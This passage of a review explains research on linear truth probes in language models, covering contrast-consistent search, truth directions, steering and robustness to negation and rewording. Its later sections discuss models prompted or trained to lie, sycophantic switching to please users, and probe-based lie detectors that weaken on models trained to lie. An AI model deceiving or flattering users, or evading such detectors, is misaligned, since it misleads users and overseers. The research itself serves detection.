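The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. If the probe gives 0.9 to "cats are mammals" and 0.2 to its negation, the probabilities add up to 1.1, and the loss is (1.1 − 1)² = 0.01. The second term, the confidence loss, is the square of the smaller probability, here 0.2² = 0.04.

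A useless probe can minimize either term alone. A probe that gives 0.5 to every text has a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25. A probe that gives 0 to every text has a confidence loss of 0, since the smaller probability in each pair is 0, but a consistency loss of 1. Both terms are zero only when the probe gives 1 to one text in each pair and 0 to the other.

The loss does not determine which member of a pair gets the 1. A probe that labels every true statement false and every false one true does equally well, so Burns and colleagues use whichever of the two labelings gives the higher accuracy. A probe could also reach zero loss by tracking a property unrelated to truth. For example, it would be perfectly consistent and confident if it assigned 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for every question about animals, and the reverse for every other question. The method depends on networks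 encoding few properties besides truth with this structure.

Burns and colleagues tried CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, where the statement to judge was that the review is positive. On average, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for linear probes trained with labels. These averages exclude one model that had trained on most of the datasets. On GPT-J, the only GPT-style model of the six, CCS reached 61.7%, well below the 78.1% for a probe trained with labels. So CCS missed a good deal of the information that a linear probe could read from the activations.

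A further experiment tried to make models output wrong answers while their activations still represented the right ones. The researchers put wrongly answered questions before each test question to get the models to imitate the mistakes. Most models were hardly affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so in this case the activations still distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

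### Plain statements about cities, words and numbers

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) makes the most detailed case for a truth direction. It studies LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using statements so simple that the models had very likely learned whether they were true. If a probe failed, missing knowledge would be an unlikely explanation, so the failure would count as evidence against a truth direction.

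The statements in each of Marks and Tegmark's curated datasets follow one template, which places a city in a country, translates a Spanish word, or compares two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. They also negated the city and translation statements with "not", and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". To remove accidental clues, they chose the countries in the false statements, among other steps, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. Each half of an "and" statement was true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the whole statement was true half the time. They added less tidy test sets from earlier work, including Azaria and Mitchell's statements about companies.

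First they looked for the place where a model might encode truth. They gave it two labelled statements, followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. In a second run they replaced Chicago with Toronto, which made the statement true. They then copied activations from the second run into the first, one position and one layer at a time, and checked which copies pushed the model's answer towards "TRUE". In the 13B model, copies had this effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and just before the answer. The activations at the name presumably encode which city it is, and those just before the answer already encode the output word. The last word of the statement and its full stop are therefore the most likely place for a judgment about the whole statement. The 70B model showed the same pattern for cities but not for translations.

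Marks and Tegmark then took activations from the end of each statement, leaving out the labelled examples so that the model was not prompted to judge truth. They plotted the activations along their first two principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Although this technique uses no labels, true and false statements from the curated datasets formed visibly separate groups in the 13B and 70B models. The separation is partly due to the datasets, whose statements differ little apart from the names and the truth value. It still shows that truth, or something closely correlated with it, is among the largest differences that remain.

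The direction that separates true from false statements sometimes differed between kinds of statement, depending on the model's size and the layer. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface properties, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions, and they shared a direction only in the 70B model. Similarly, in the early layers of the 13B model, the direction for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two were at right angles, and finally they were roughly the same.

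Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers encode something like close association. "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" both pair closely associated names, but the first is true and the second false. Association correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones, which would give the two kinds of statement opposite directions. To represent truth, later layers have to combine association with the presence of the word "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reported that truth probes in early layers mainly capture whether a sentence is negated.

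A linear probe cannot combine association and negation in this way by itself. Suppose it scores a statement by adding one amount for close association and another for "not". To label statements correctly, it would have to score "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in Peru" above its cut-off, and "Beijing is not in China" and "Beijing is in Peru" below it. This is impossible because each pair contains one close association and one "not", so both pairs have the same total score. If a linear probe labels all four kinds of statement correctly, the network has already combined association and negation.

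### Transfer and the probability control

A general truth direction should also work on subjects absent from the probe's training data. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons labelled the Spanish translation statements as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. The two sets share almost no vocabulary, and knowing that eighty-one is larger than fifty-four does not help with translating "silla". This is the study's strongest evidence that the direction does not depend on wording. It also goes beyond what Azaria and Mitchell found, since the probe is linear and trained on one narrow subject.

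Transfer improved in larger models and when the training set included opposites. Adding negated city statements mostly improved transfer to negated translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, even though the other datasets do not resemble number comparisons. Opposites presumably make it harder for a probe to rely on a property like association. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) has since proposed that general and subject-specific truth directions coexist.

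To separate truth from text probability, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset of 10,000 passages that contain no factual statements. An earlier 13B model generated the passages, and each ends in either the model's most probable token or its 100th most probable. A probe trained to distinguish the two kinds of ending learns about probability but not about truth.

This probe labelled the plain translations accurately, as expected from the 0.95 correlation between whether these statements are true and the log probability that the 70B model assigns them. The correlation becomes negative when the statements contain "not". It is −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. For example, the 70B model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. The probability probe did worse than guessing on datasets like these.

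A probe that succeeds on both plain and negated statements cannot be measuring probability alone, but Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that with simple, uncontroversial statements they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "easy to verify". They also compared trained models of different sizes rather than a trained model with an untrained copy, although the 7B model's weaker results suggest that the direction is not present before training.

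### The best classifier and the best direction for steering

Researchers usually fit a linear probe by logistic regression, which looks for the direction that best predicts the labels. Marks and Tegmark also used a simpler probe. They average the activations of the true statements to get μ⁺ and those of the false ones to get μ⁻, and take the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of an activation x is its dot product with θ. When the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, they correct the direction to

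Σ⁻¹θ

where Σ is the covariance matrix. It records how much each coordinate varies within the true and the false group, and how the coordinates vary together.

An example with two coordinates shows what the correction does. Let the true statements have the mean (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so that θ = (2, 0), and let

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The entry 0.8 means that an activation that lies too far to the right usually also lies too high. The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so by itself it is useless for telling them apart. But it shows how much of the first coordinate is probably random variation. The inverse of the matrix is

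Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]]

and multiplying it by θ gives about (5.6, −4.4). The corrected probe rewards a high first coordinate and subtracts for a high second one.

Suppose a false statement has the activation (0.5, 1.2). The plain probe computes 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is above zero, so it wrongly labels the statement true. The corrected probe computes 5.6 × 0.5 − 4.4 × 1.2, or about −2.5, and labels it false. If both groups follow a normal distribution, the correction raises accuracy from 84% to 95%. The gain depends on the dataset. If the two coordinates varied independently in a new set of texts, the corrected probe's accuracy would fall to 78%, while the plain probe's would stay at 84%.

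Steering is a different task, because it requires turning the average false activation into the average true one, which means adding (2, 0), or θ. Marks and Tegmark scale each probe's direction so that adding it raises the average false activation to that probe's average true score. For the corrected direction, this step is about (1.2, −1.0), and it takes (−1, 0) to (0.2, −1.0). The corrected probe gives this point the same score as the average true activation, but the first coordinate has moved only about 60% of the way, and the second has moved by a full standard deviation. If later layers use the first coordinate for truth and the second for something else, the step is too weak and has a side effect.

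Adding θ avoids both problems because it moves the average false activation exactly onto the average true one. Any linear read-out in the later layers then gives the same result as for an average true statement. Logistic regression resembles the corrected probe, and Marks and Tegmark prove that the two find the same direction if the data are normally distributed, both groups vary in the same way and there is enough data. A direction that classifies better can therefore be worse for steering.

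### Turning false statements into true ones

Marks and Tegmark tested this on the Spanish translations. Each prompt contained two labelled translations and a third for the model to label. The researchers added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted it if it was true. They then measured how far the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" moved towards its normal value for statements with the opposite truth value. A result of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

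| Training statements and type of probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
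| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Probable and improbable text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Steering with a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations almost completely reversed the models' true/false labels for statements about Spanish words. The later layers evidently respond to something common to both subjects, which is good evidence that the models use the direction to produce their answers. In the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction had a much larger effect than the logistic regression direction, although both probes classified the translations about equally well. The two-coordinate example predicts this gap between classifying and steering. The gap is smaller in the 70B model, where logistic regression did slightly better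 at making the model label true statements as false.

The last row of the table is a problem for the claim that the models use truth. The difference of means between probable and improbable text, learned without any factual statements, moved the 13B model 70% of the way from false to true. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but pointed to the correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability in the translations. The interventions used only plain translations, where a push towards "probable" and a push towards "true" should have similar effects. Repeating the interventions on negated translations would separate the two effects. So the evidence that the direction is about truth rather than probability comes from the accuracy tests, not the interventions.

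Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified translations as true or false more accurately than probes trained on "larger than" statements alone. Yet in the 13B model, their difference-of-means direction had less effect when used to shift the verdict from false to true (0.26 instead of 0.71), which has not yet been explained. A "TRUE" or "FALSE" verdict is also a narrow kind of behaviour, and Marks and Tegmark did not test whether a model steered to accept a wrong translation would then use the word in that sense.

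In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) had earlier steered models as they generated whole answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, and trained a separate probe for each attention head of the first LLaMA 7B (each attention layer has several heads working in parallel). The best probe distinguished true from false answers with 83.3% accuracy. The researchers then shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes towards truth at every token the model generated.

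They scored the answers on both truthfulness and informativeness, because a model can avoid stating falsehoods by always replying "I have no comment". LLaMA scored 30.5% without steering and 31.2% with a random direction. Steering raised the score to 33.4% with the CCS direction, 34.8% with the probe's own direction and 42.3% with the difference of means. Here too, the direction fitted for classification was not the best one for steering. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering doubled the score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

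The experiment is not enough to support the suggestion by Li, Patel and colleagues that training on text gives a model "a world model of real-world truths". Models can score well on TruthfulQA by avoiding popular errors, so the shift may have made answers more cautious rather than drawing on facts stored in the models. Stronger steering did produce more refusals to comment. Accuracy on ordinary factual questions rose less, from 46.6% to 51.3% on one multiple-choice test and from 89.6% to 91.1% on another.

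### Truth probes and dictionary features

A truth probe and a sparse autoencoder both produce directions, but only the probe uses labels. The probe will find a direction that separates the labelled examples if one exists, even if the network has no single feature for the property. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a network with one direction for red things and another for triangles. If these are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the direction (1, 1) gives a red triangle a score of 2, a red square or blue triangle 1, and a blue square 0. A probe with a cut-off of 1.5 therefore detects red triangles perfectly, although the network has no feature for them.

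A truth probe might likewise add up separate features, such as one for correct translations and one for cities in the right country. Probes trained on numbers transfer to translations, which is evidence against complete separation, because a probe trained only on numbers cannot learn how to weight a translation feature. An autoencoder, which is trained without labels, could in principle find the separate features. But autoencoder dictionaries are incomplete, so a truth direction could exist even if no latent for truth appears in them.

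Researchers can also combine the two methods. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) records which autoencoder features are active when a model judges whether a claim is correct, then trains a logistic regression on those features with labels. An L1 penalty keeps most of the weights at zero, so the resulting truth direction is made of a limited number of dictionary features, which researchers can inspect one by one.

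Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, started from a finished truth probe and took it apart. The probe comes from Bürger and colleagues' *Truth is Universal* (2024), and its direction w is meant to track truth in plain and negated statements alike. Tiwari's team fitted it to Gemma 2 9B Instruct while the model had instructions to answer incorrectly. It still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. If an autoencoder rebuilds the activation x as a sum of features, the probe's score divides up in the same way:

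w · x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) (w · dᵢ)

leaving out a constant. Each feature contributes its strength fᵢ multiplied by cᵢ = w · dᵢ, the alignment of its direction with the probe.

The researchers ranked the 16,384 features by alignment with the probe, and again by how much a tiny change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 on both lists, though chance would give fewer than one. Ablating the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed the model's answer on 6.1% of statements, compared with 12.1% for 16 features that ranked high on both lists and 0.8% for 16 random features. Removing the probe's entire direction changed the answer on 18.1%, so the direction affects the answers, but most answers stay the same without it at this layer.

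Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features a probe reads may not be those the model uses, but another of their results narrows this conclusion. Alignment ignores how strongly a feature fires. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 that is never active contributes nothing to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and a strength of 20 contributes 2. When the team chose the 16 features by their actual contribution to the score, removing them changed more answers (17.6%) and shifted the probe's score more than removing any other set of 16. The features that contribute most to this probe's score therefore matter to the model as well, but alignment alone is not a reliable way to find them.

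The study also shows that high accuracy does little to determine a probe's direction. Logistic regression probes labelled at least 98% of their training statements correctly whatever penalty the researchers set on large weights. But the probe with no penalty and the one with the strongest penalty shared almost none of their 30 most important features. Someone inspecting a probe to learn how the model represents truth would therefore get a different answer depending on which probe they chose.

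All of this evidence comes from one layer of one model and one autoencoder, with the model instructed to deceive. In a run with 800 statements, removing the 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but that explains only part of the imbalance, since 12% of the "True" answers changed and only 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. In this setting, the features affect how readily the model answers "True", which is not the same as encoding whether the statement is true.

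## Does the truth direction follow truth or features of the sentence?

A probe can separate true statements from false ones by tracking any property that correlates with truth in its training data, such as how often the names in a statement occur together. To find out what a probe tracks, researchers look for texts in which that correlation breaks down, and have tried negations, misspellings, translations, fiction and lies told to please a user. Their conclusions range from a universal truth direction to no stable representation of truth. Some of these studies contradict one another, but others differ only because they measure different things.

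### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30B. At the three late layers they tried, it correctly labelled 81–83% of statements in a held-out set of scientific facts and 72–77% in a set about companies. They then negated statements from both sets, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The classifier correctly labelled only 37–41% of the negated scientific statements and 43–56% of the negated company statements.

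An accuracy of 37% is more informative than 50% would have been. Reversing every label would have given 63%, so the classifier was using a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suspected that early layers represent close association between names, which would produce this pattern.

When Levinstein and Herrmann added the plain versions of the test statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only to 53–60%. The plain versions may have contributed to the errors, because a classifier that has learned to label the activation for "The earth orbits the sun" as true will tend to give its negation the same label if the two activations are similar. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had probably not found a representation of truth. That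 conclusion is fair, but the network might still contain a truth direction that the classifier did not learn from this training data.

*Truth is Universal* explains the reversal geometrically. Bürger and colleagues collected statements on six topics, together with their negations, and approximated each activation as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and form. The number τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for plain statements but from true to false for negated ones.

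Suppose t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). After subtracting μ, a true plain statement lies at (1, 2) and a false one at (−1, −2), while a true negated statement lies at (1, −2) and a false one at (−1, 2). A probe trained only on plain statements cannot separate t_G from t_P. If its direction is the difference between the true and false averages, it points along (1, 2). It scores a true plain statement 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and a false one −5, so it labels all plain statements correctly. But it scores a true negated statement 1 − 4 = −3 and a false one 3, so it labels every negated statement incorrectly.

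A true negated statement scores |t_G|² − |t_P|², so the probe misclassifies negated statements if t_P is longer than t_G, cannot separate true ones from false ones if the lengths are equal, and classifies them correctly if t_G is longer. The table shows the scores when t_G has length 1.

| Length of t_P | True, plain | False, plain | True, negated | False, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −5 | −3 | 3 |
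| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

If the training set contains equal numbers of plain and negated statements, t_P cancels out of both averages, and the difference between them points along t_G.

Bürger and colleagues learned both directions from layer 12 of LLaMA 3 8B Instruct and tested them on held-out topics. The AUROC along t_G was close to 1 for both plain and negated statements, while the AUROC along t_P was close to 1 for plain statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found similar pairs of directions in models from Google and Mistral. They did not find a third direction of comparable importance when they added statements with "and" or "or", or statements in German.

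That study looked at a single layer of each model. Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. From layer 4 on, a probe trained on plain statements about cities separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly. On their negations, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers t_G accounted for more than t_P. Since variance grows with the square of length, this is the same progression as in the table, whose first row has a ratio of 4 to 1.

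This fits Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that only the later layers combine association with negation. Because the balance shifts from layer to layer, Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the processing rather than a fixed property of truth directions. But the choice of layer cannot fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, where the general direction should already dominate. Their model was older, their statements were more varied than sentences about cities, and their classifier was not linear. Any of these differences might be responsible.

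### The most prominent feature in the data

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for truth without labels by comparing each statement with its denial. This should prevent it from picking up association instead of truth, but the method relies on truth being easy to find. Burns and colleagues argued that truth may be a salient feature of the activations, because CCS often worked well with few examples and a single prompt, and simpler clustering methods applied to the same pairs did nearly as well.

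In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues reject the argument and prove that arbitrary features satisfy the CCS loss as well as knowledge does. One example is the probe from the previous section, which tracked only whether a question was about animals.

As a defender of CCS can point out, a linear probe can use only those properties that the network encodes in a suitable form. Which of these CCS finds then depends on which is most prominent, and that varies with the text. If each film review comes with a friend's opinion of the film, whether the answer agrees with the friend has the same structure as whether the answer is true. In two experiments, Farquhar's team introduced distracting features, and CCS and other unsupervised methods learned those instead of knowledge. The features these methods found also changed with the wording of the prompt,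 and the team saw no principled reason to choose one prompt over another.

Results from *Truth is Universal* support the same conclusion. On new topics, CCS averaged 84.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points between training runs. Three methods that used labels averaged 92–95% and varied by less than one point. The wide variation in CCS would be expected if its loss does not determine the direction.

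This objection is much weaker against probes trained with labels. Such a probe can confuse truth only with a property that matches the labels throughout its training data. Researchers can rule out more of these properties by varying the data, as Marks and Tegmark did with negations.

### Typos, translations and word order

A probe trained on clean sentences may fail on misspelled ones because the network no longer distinguishes true from false, or because it now does so along a different direction. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases by training and testing a new probe on each altered version of the statements. A new probe can adjust to a change of direction, so if it also fails, the activations at that layer no longer contain the distinction in a form that such a probe can read.

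The team tested ten models on Azaria and Mitchell's statements and on three sets of questions with candidate answers (TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU, a large collection of exam questions). They added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged clauses in the style of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They used a linear probe, a non-linear probe, and a third method that asked the model whether a statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

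Average perplexity measures how unfamiliar each version was to the model, and is higher when the model assigns the tokens lower probability. On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slopes of the fitted lines for two models, and a more negative slope means a faster decline.

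| Model and method | Azaria and Mitchell's statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Llama 8B, non-linear probe | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 8B, own verdict | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |
| Llama 70B, linear probe | −0.98 | −2.14 | −1.42 | −3.35 |
| Llama 70B, non-linear probe | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
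| Llama 70B, own verdict | −0.37 | −1.36 | −0.73 | −0.92 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge depends on a superficial resemblance to their training text, and that larger models may be even more brittle. The evidence for the second claim is weak. They probed only layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the last layer and the eighth from last, which leaves out the entire middle of the 80-layer 70B model. That model's own verdicts also declined much more slowly than its probes did, so the probes must have missed some of the information it was still using to judge misspelled statements.

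The slopes are also hard to compare. Haller's team describe them as standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor cannot be below −1, so their unit is unclear. If typos raise a larger model's perplexity less, its results cover a narrower range of perplexity, and the same loss of AUROC would give a steeper line. A flat line shows robustness only if the AUROC was high to begin with. The team therefore left a 1B model, whose AUROC on the original statements was only 0.59, out of the comparison of sizes.

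A more basic problem with using perplexity to measure unfamiliar wording is that it also rises when a text becomes hard to understand. Punctuation every five characters could prevent a model from recognising the city in a sentence, leaving it unable to judge whether the sentence is true. A typo can also turn a true statement such as "Bamako is in Mali" into a false one, "Bamako is in Bali", and a changed digit can do the same to a statement about an atomic number. The original label is then wrong, and a probe that disagrees with it may be right.

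Haller and colleagues repeated the test on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording, and the decline was at least as steep. Missing knowledge alone therefore does not explain the decline, but the model may still have been unable to parse the altered text. They also counted how often six-token sequences from the statements occur in the public training data of the model OLMo. Statements with lower counts had higher perplexity (correlation −0.69). This supports perplexity as a measure of familiarity, but garbling a sentence makes it both rarer and harder to parse. A better control would test whether the model can restore the original sentence, or whether the performance of a probe for the city's name declines at the same rate.

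The Yoda sentences avoid much of this problem because their words stay intact. The AUROC again fell in proportion to the rise in perplexity, which is better evidence that the representation depends on familiar wording. Translation lowered the AUROC even more, although it did not measurably raise perplexity.

The translation result conflicts with *Truth is Universal*, where probes trained on English were only a few percentage points less accurate on German. That test was harder because the probes had no German training data. Translation quality may explain the difference. Bürger, a native speaker of German, checked his translations by hand, whereas Haller's team used a machine translation model. Most of Bürger's statements also followed simple templates. Retraining probes on checked French and Spanish translations would help to resolve the conflict.

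The two studies' findings on negation are consistent. Retrained probes separated true from false negated statements as well as plain ones, so Haller and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the trained probe and not to the model's representation. However, they trained and tested the probes on the same mixture of topics, so their result shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that this information lies along one direction for every topic.

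### Context and difficulty

The text around a statement can also change a probe's result. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements or short conversations did very poorly on longer conversations, unless the lie came at the end. Adding a fixed closing sentence that prompted the model to think about truths and lies in the conversation improved the probes' results considerably. This suggests that the model could still recover the information but did not carry it forward to the last token unless prompted.

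Poulis and colleagues found a similar effect with single statements. They presented statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" either alone or after a question asking whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the truth directions in the two conditions were almost at right angles. But probes trained on arithmetic worked better on statements about cities when the question was included.

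Schouten and colleagues, in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), put affirmed or negated premises before the statement they probed, and found that the truth directions were also sensitive to this context. This sensitivity is sometimes appropriate. If a story has moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model that follows the story should treat "The tower is in Rome" as true within it. Such a direction tracks what is true given the text rather than what is true of the world. It would be a fault if an irrelevant premise changed the result.

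Probes also transfer less well when a statement takes several steps to check. Poulis's team used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on these statements separated true from false ones with an AUROC of 0.82, but a probe trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the same statements. The activations therefore contained a good deal of information about whether the statements with longer lists were true, but in a form that the probe trained on shorter lists missed. A probe trained on arithmetic statements with one operation separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96, but a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

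These failures are hard to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models, the largest of which had only 9 billion parameters, could answer the harder questions. If a model has not worked out the value of (37 + 15)/(12 − 8), no direction in its activations can separate right from wrong results. The harder statements were also longer, so length may have contributed to the failures.

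### True statements and correct answers

Some of the strongest claims against a general truth direction come from tests on different kinds of task. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2025) found that probes transfer between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but not between very different ones. Orgad and colleagues concluded that language models encode several notions of truthfulness, according to *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., 2026). *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian et al., 2025) reported that truth directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles.

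*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* places both studies in a separate line of research, on whether the model's own output is correct. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false whoever wrote it, and a probe for the truth of statements should detect that. But if a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital, a probe for correctness might predict the mistake from signs of uncertainty, without the model representing any statement as false. Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) even predicted from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly, before it had produced an answer that could be true or false.

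A model's uncertainty about a sum may look quite different from its uncertainty about a historical date. Poor transfer between such tasks is evidence against a universal detector of the model's mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model has a common representation of the truth of statements it reads.

Armstrong and colleagues come closer to testing this. They gave models questions followed by correct or incorrect answers and took the average difference between the activations for the two, separately for ARC-Challenge (a set of science questions), MMLU and TruthfulQA. In two small models, the resulting directions were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities below 0.15 in absolute value. The ARC direction was useful on related MMLU subjects but failed on TruthfulQA. Armstrong's team attribute the failure to the angle between the directions, but the ARC and MMLU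 directions are also nearly at right angles, and the ARC direction still transferred to the related MMLU subjects.

Another explanation is that the direction partly follows plausibility. It would then do well on science questions, where the right answer is usually also the most plausible one, but favour the wrong answers in TruthfulQA, which are popular misconceptions. That would be the same kind of reversal as with negation.

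### When perpendicular probes agree

Ying and colleagues explain in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* why ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to transfer. It treats all dimensions equally, but activations vary a lot in some dimensions and hardly at all in others. They weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / ( √(w₁ᵀΣw₁) √(w₂ᵀΣw₂) )

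Suppose the first coordinate has variance 100, the second has variance 1, and they vary independently. The probes w₁ = (1, 3) and w₂ = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. Their weights on the second coordinate have opposite signs, but that coordinate varies too little to affect their scores much.

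Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one set worked on the other (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The 98% figure is less surprising than it looks, because the formula gives exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores are similar to those of a near-perfect probe must also do well. The measure therefore describes successful transfer more than it explains it. But it does show that truth directions at right angles, as measured by ordinary cosine similarity, are not good evidence for separate notions of truth.

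### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues' main experiment tested Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on five kinds of truth: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world. Statements that are true in fiction are false of the real world, so a direction that also works on them must follow something broader than correspondence to reality, perhaps agreement with whatever source applies.

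The same probes failed on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the "expectation-inverted" set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement followed. The researchers counted true statements as lies, because these violated the user's expectation. A probe that tracked literal truth would therefore have an AUROC close to 0, while one that tracked compliance with the instruction would score close to 1. The score of about 0.55 means that the usual truth direction tracked neither, so the request to be dishonest had disrupted it.

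The other dataset covered sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user to please them. The researchers recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked the questions again, adding a message in which a user claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. The controls were cases where the user preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it.

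Some of these changed answers may not be lies. A claim from someone with a doctorate in the subject is evidence, so the model might now encode the user's answer as more likely. If so, a truth probe that rated the new answer as true would be working properly. The model switched less often when it had been confident, which fits deference as well as flattery. Ying and colleagues kept only cases where the model had given its original answer a probability above one half, which reduces this worry but does not remove it. Their probes trained on sycophancy separated the cases almost perfectly, so the activations do differ between them. That difference could reflect honest versus dishonest answers, or only agreeing versus disagreeing with the user.

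The training that turns a language model into a chatbot seems to widen the gap. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth, except ethics, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70B model before that training and 0.62 in the chat version.

Tests of lie detectors show a related limit. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested four detectors on 31 open models whose prompts gave them instructions or motives to lie. All four, including two activation probes, worked better on more capable models. But both probes did much worse on 13 models trained to lie. Lies that come from a prompt may therefore be easier to detect than dishonesty that comes from training.

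### A general direction or a sum of specific ones

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it worked well on each, including the sycophancy and expectation-inverted sets. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single kind of truth may fail to find it.

Like the probe for red triangles in the previous section, the joint probe may add up separate directions, here for ordinary truth and for honesty towards an expert user, so it does not prove that the network has one general feature. Ying's team raise this possibility themselves. Stronger evidence would come from testing a joint probe on a kind of truth absent from its training. Ying's team cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to other tasks, whereas probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy.

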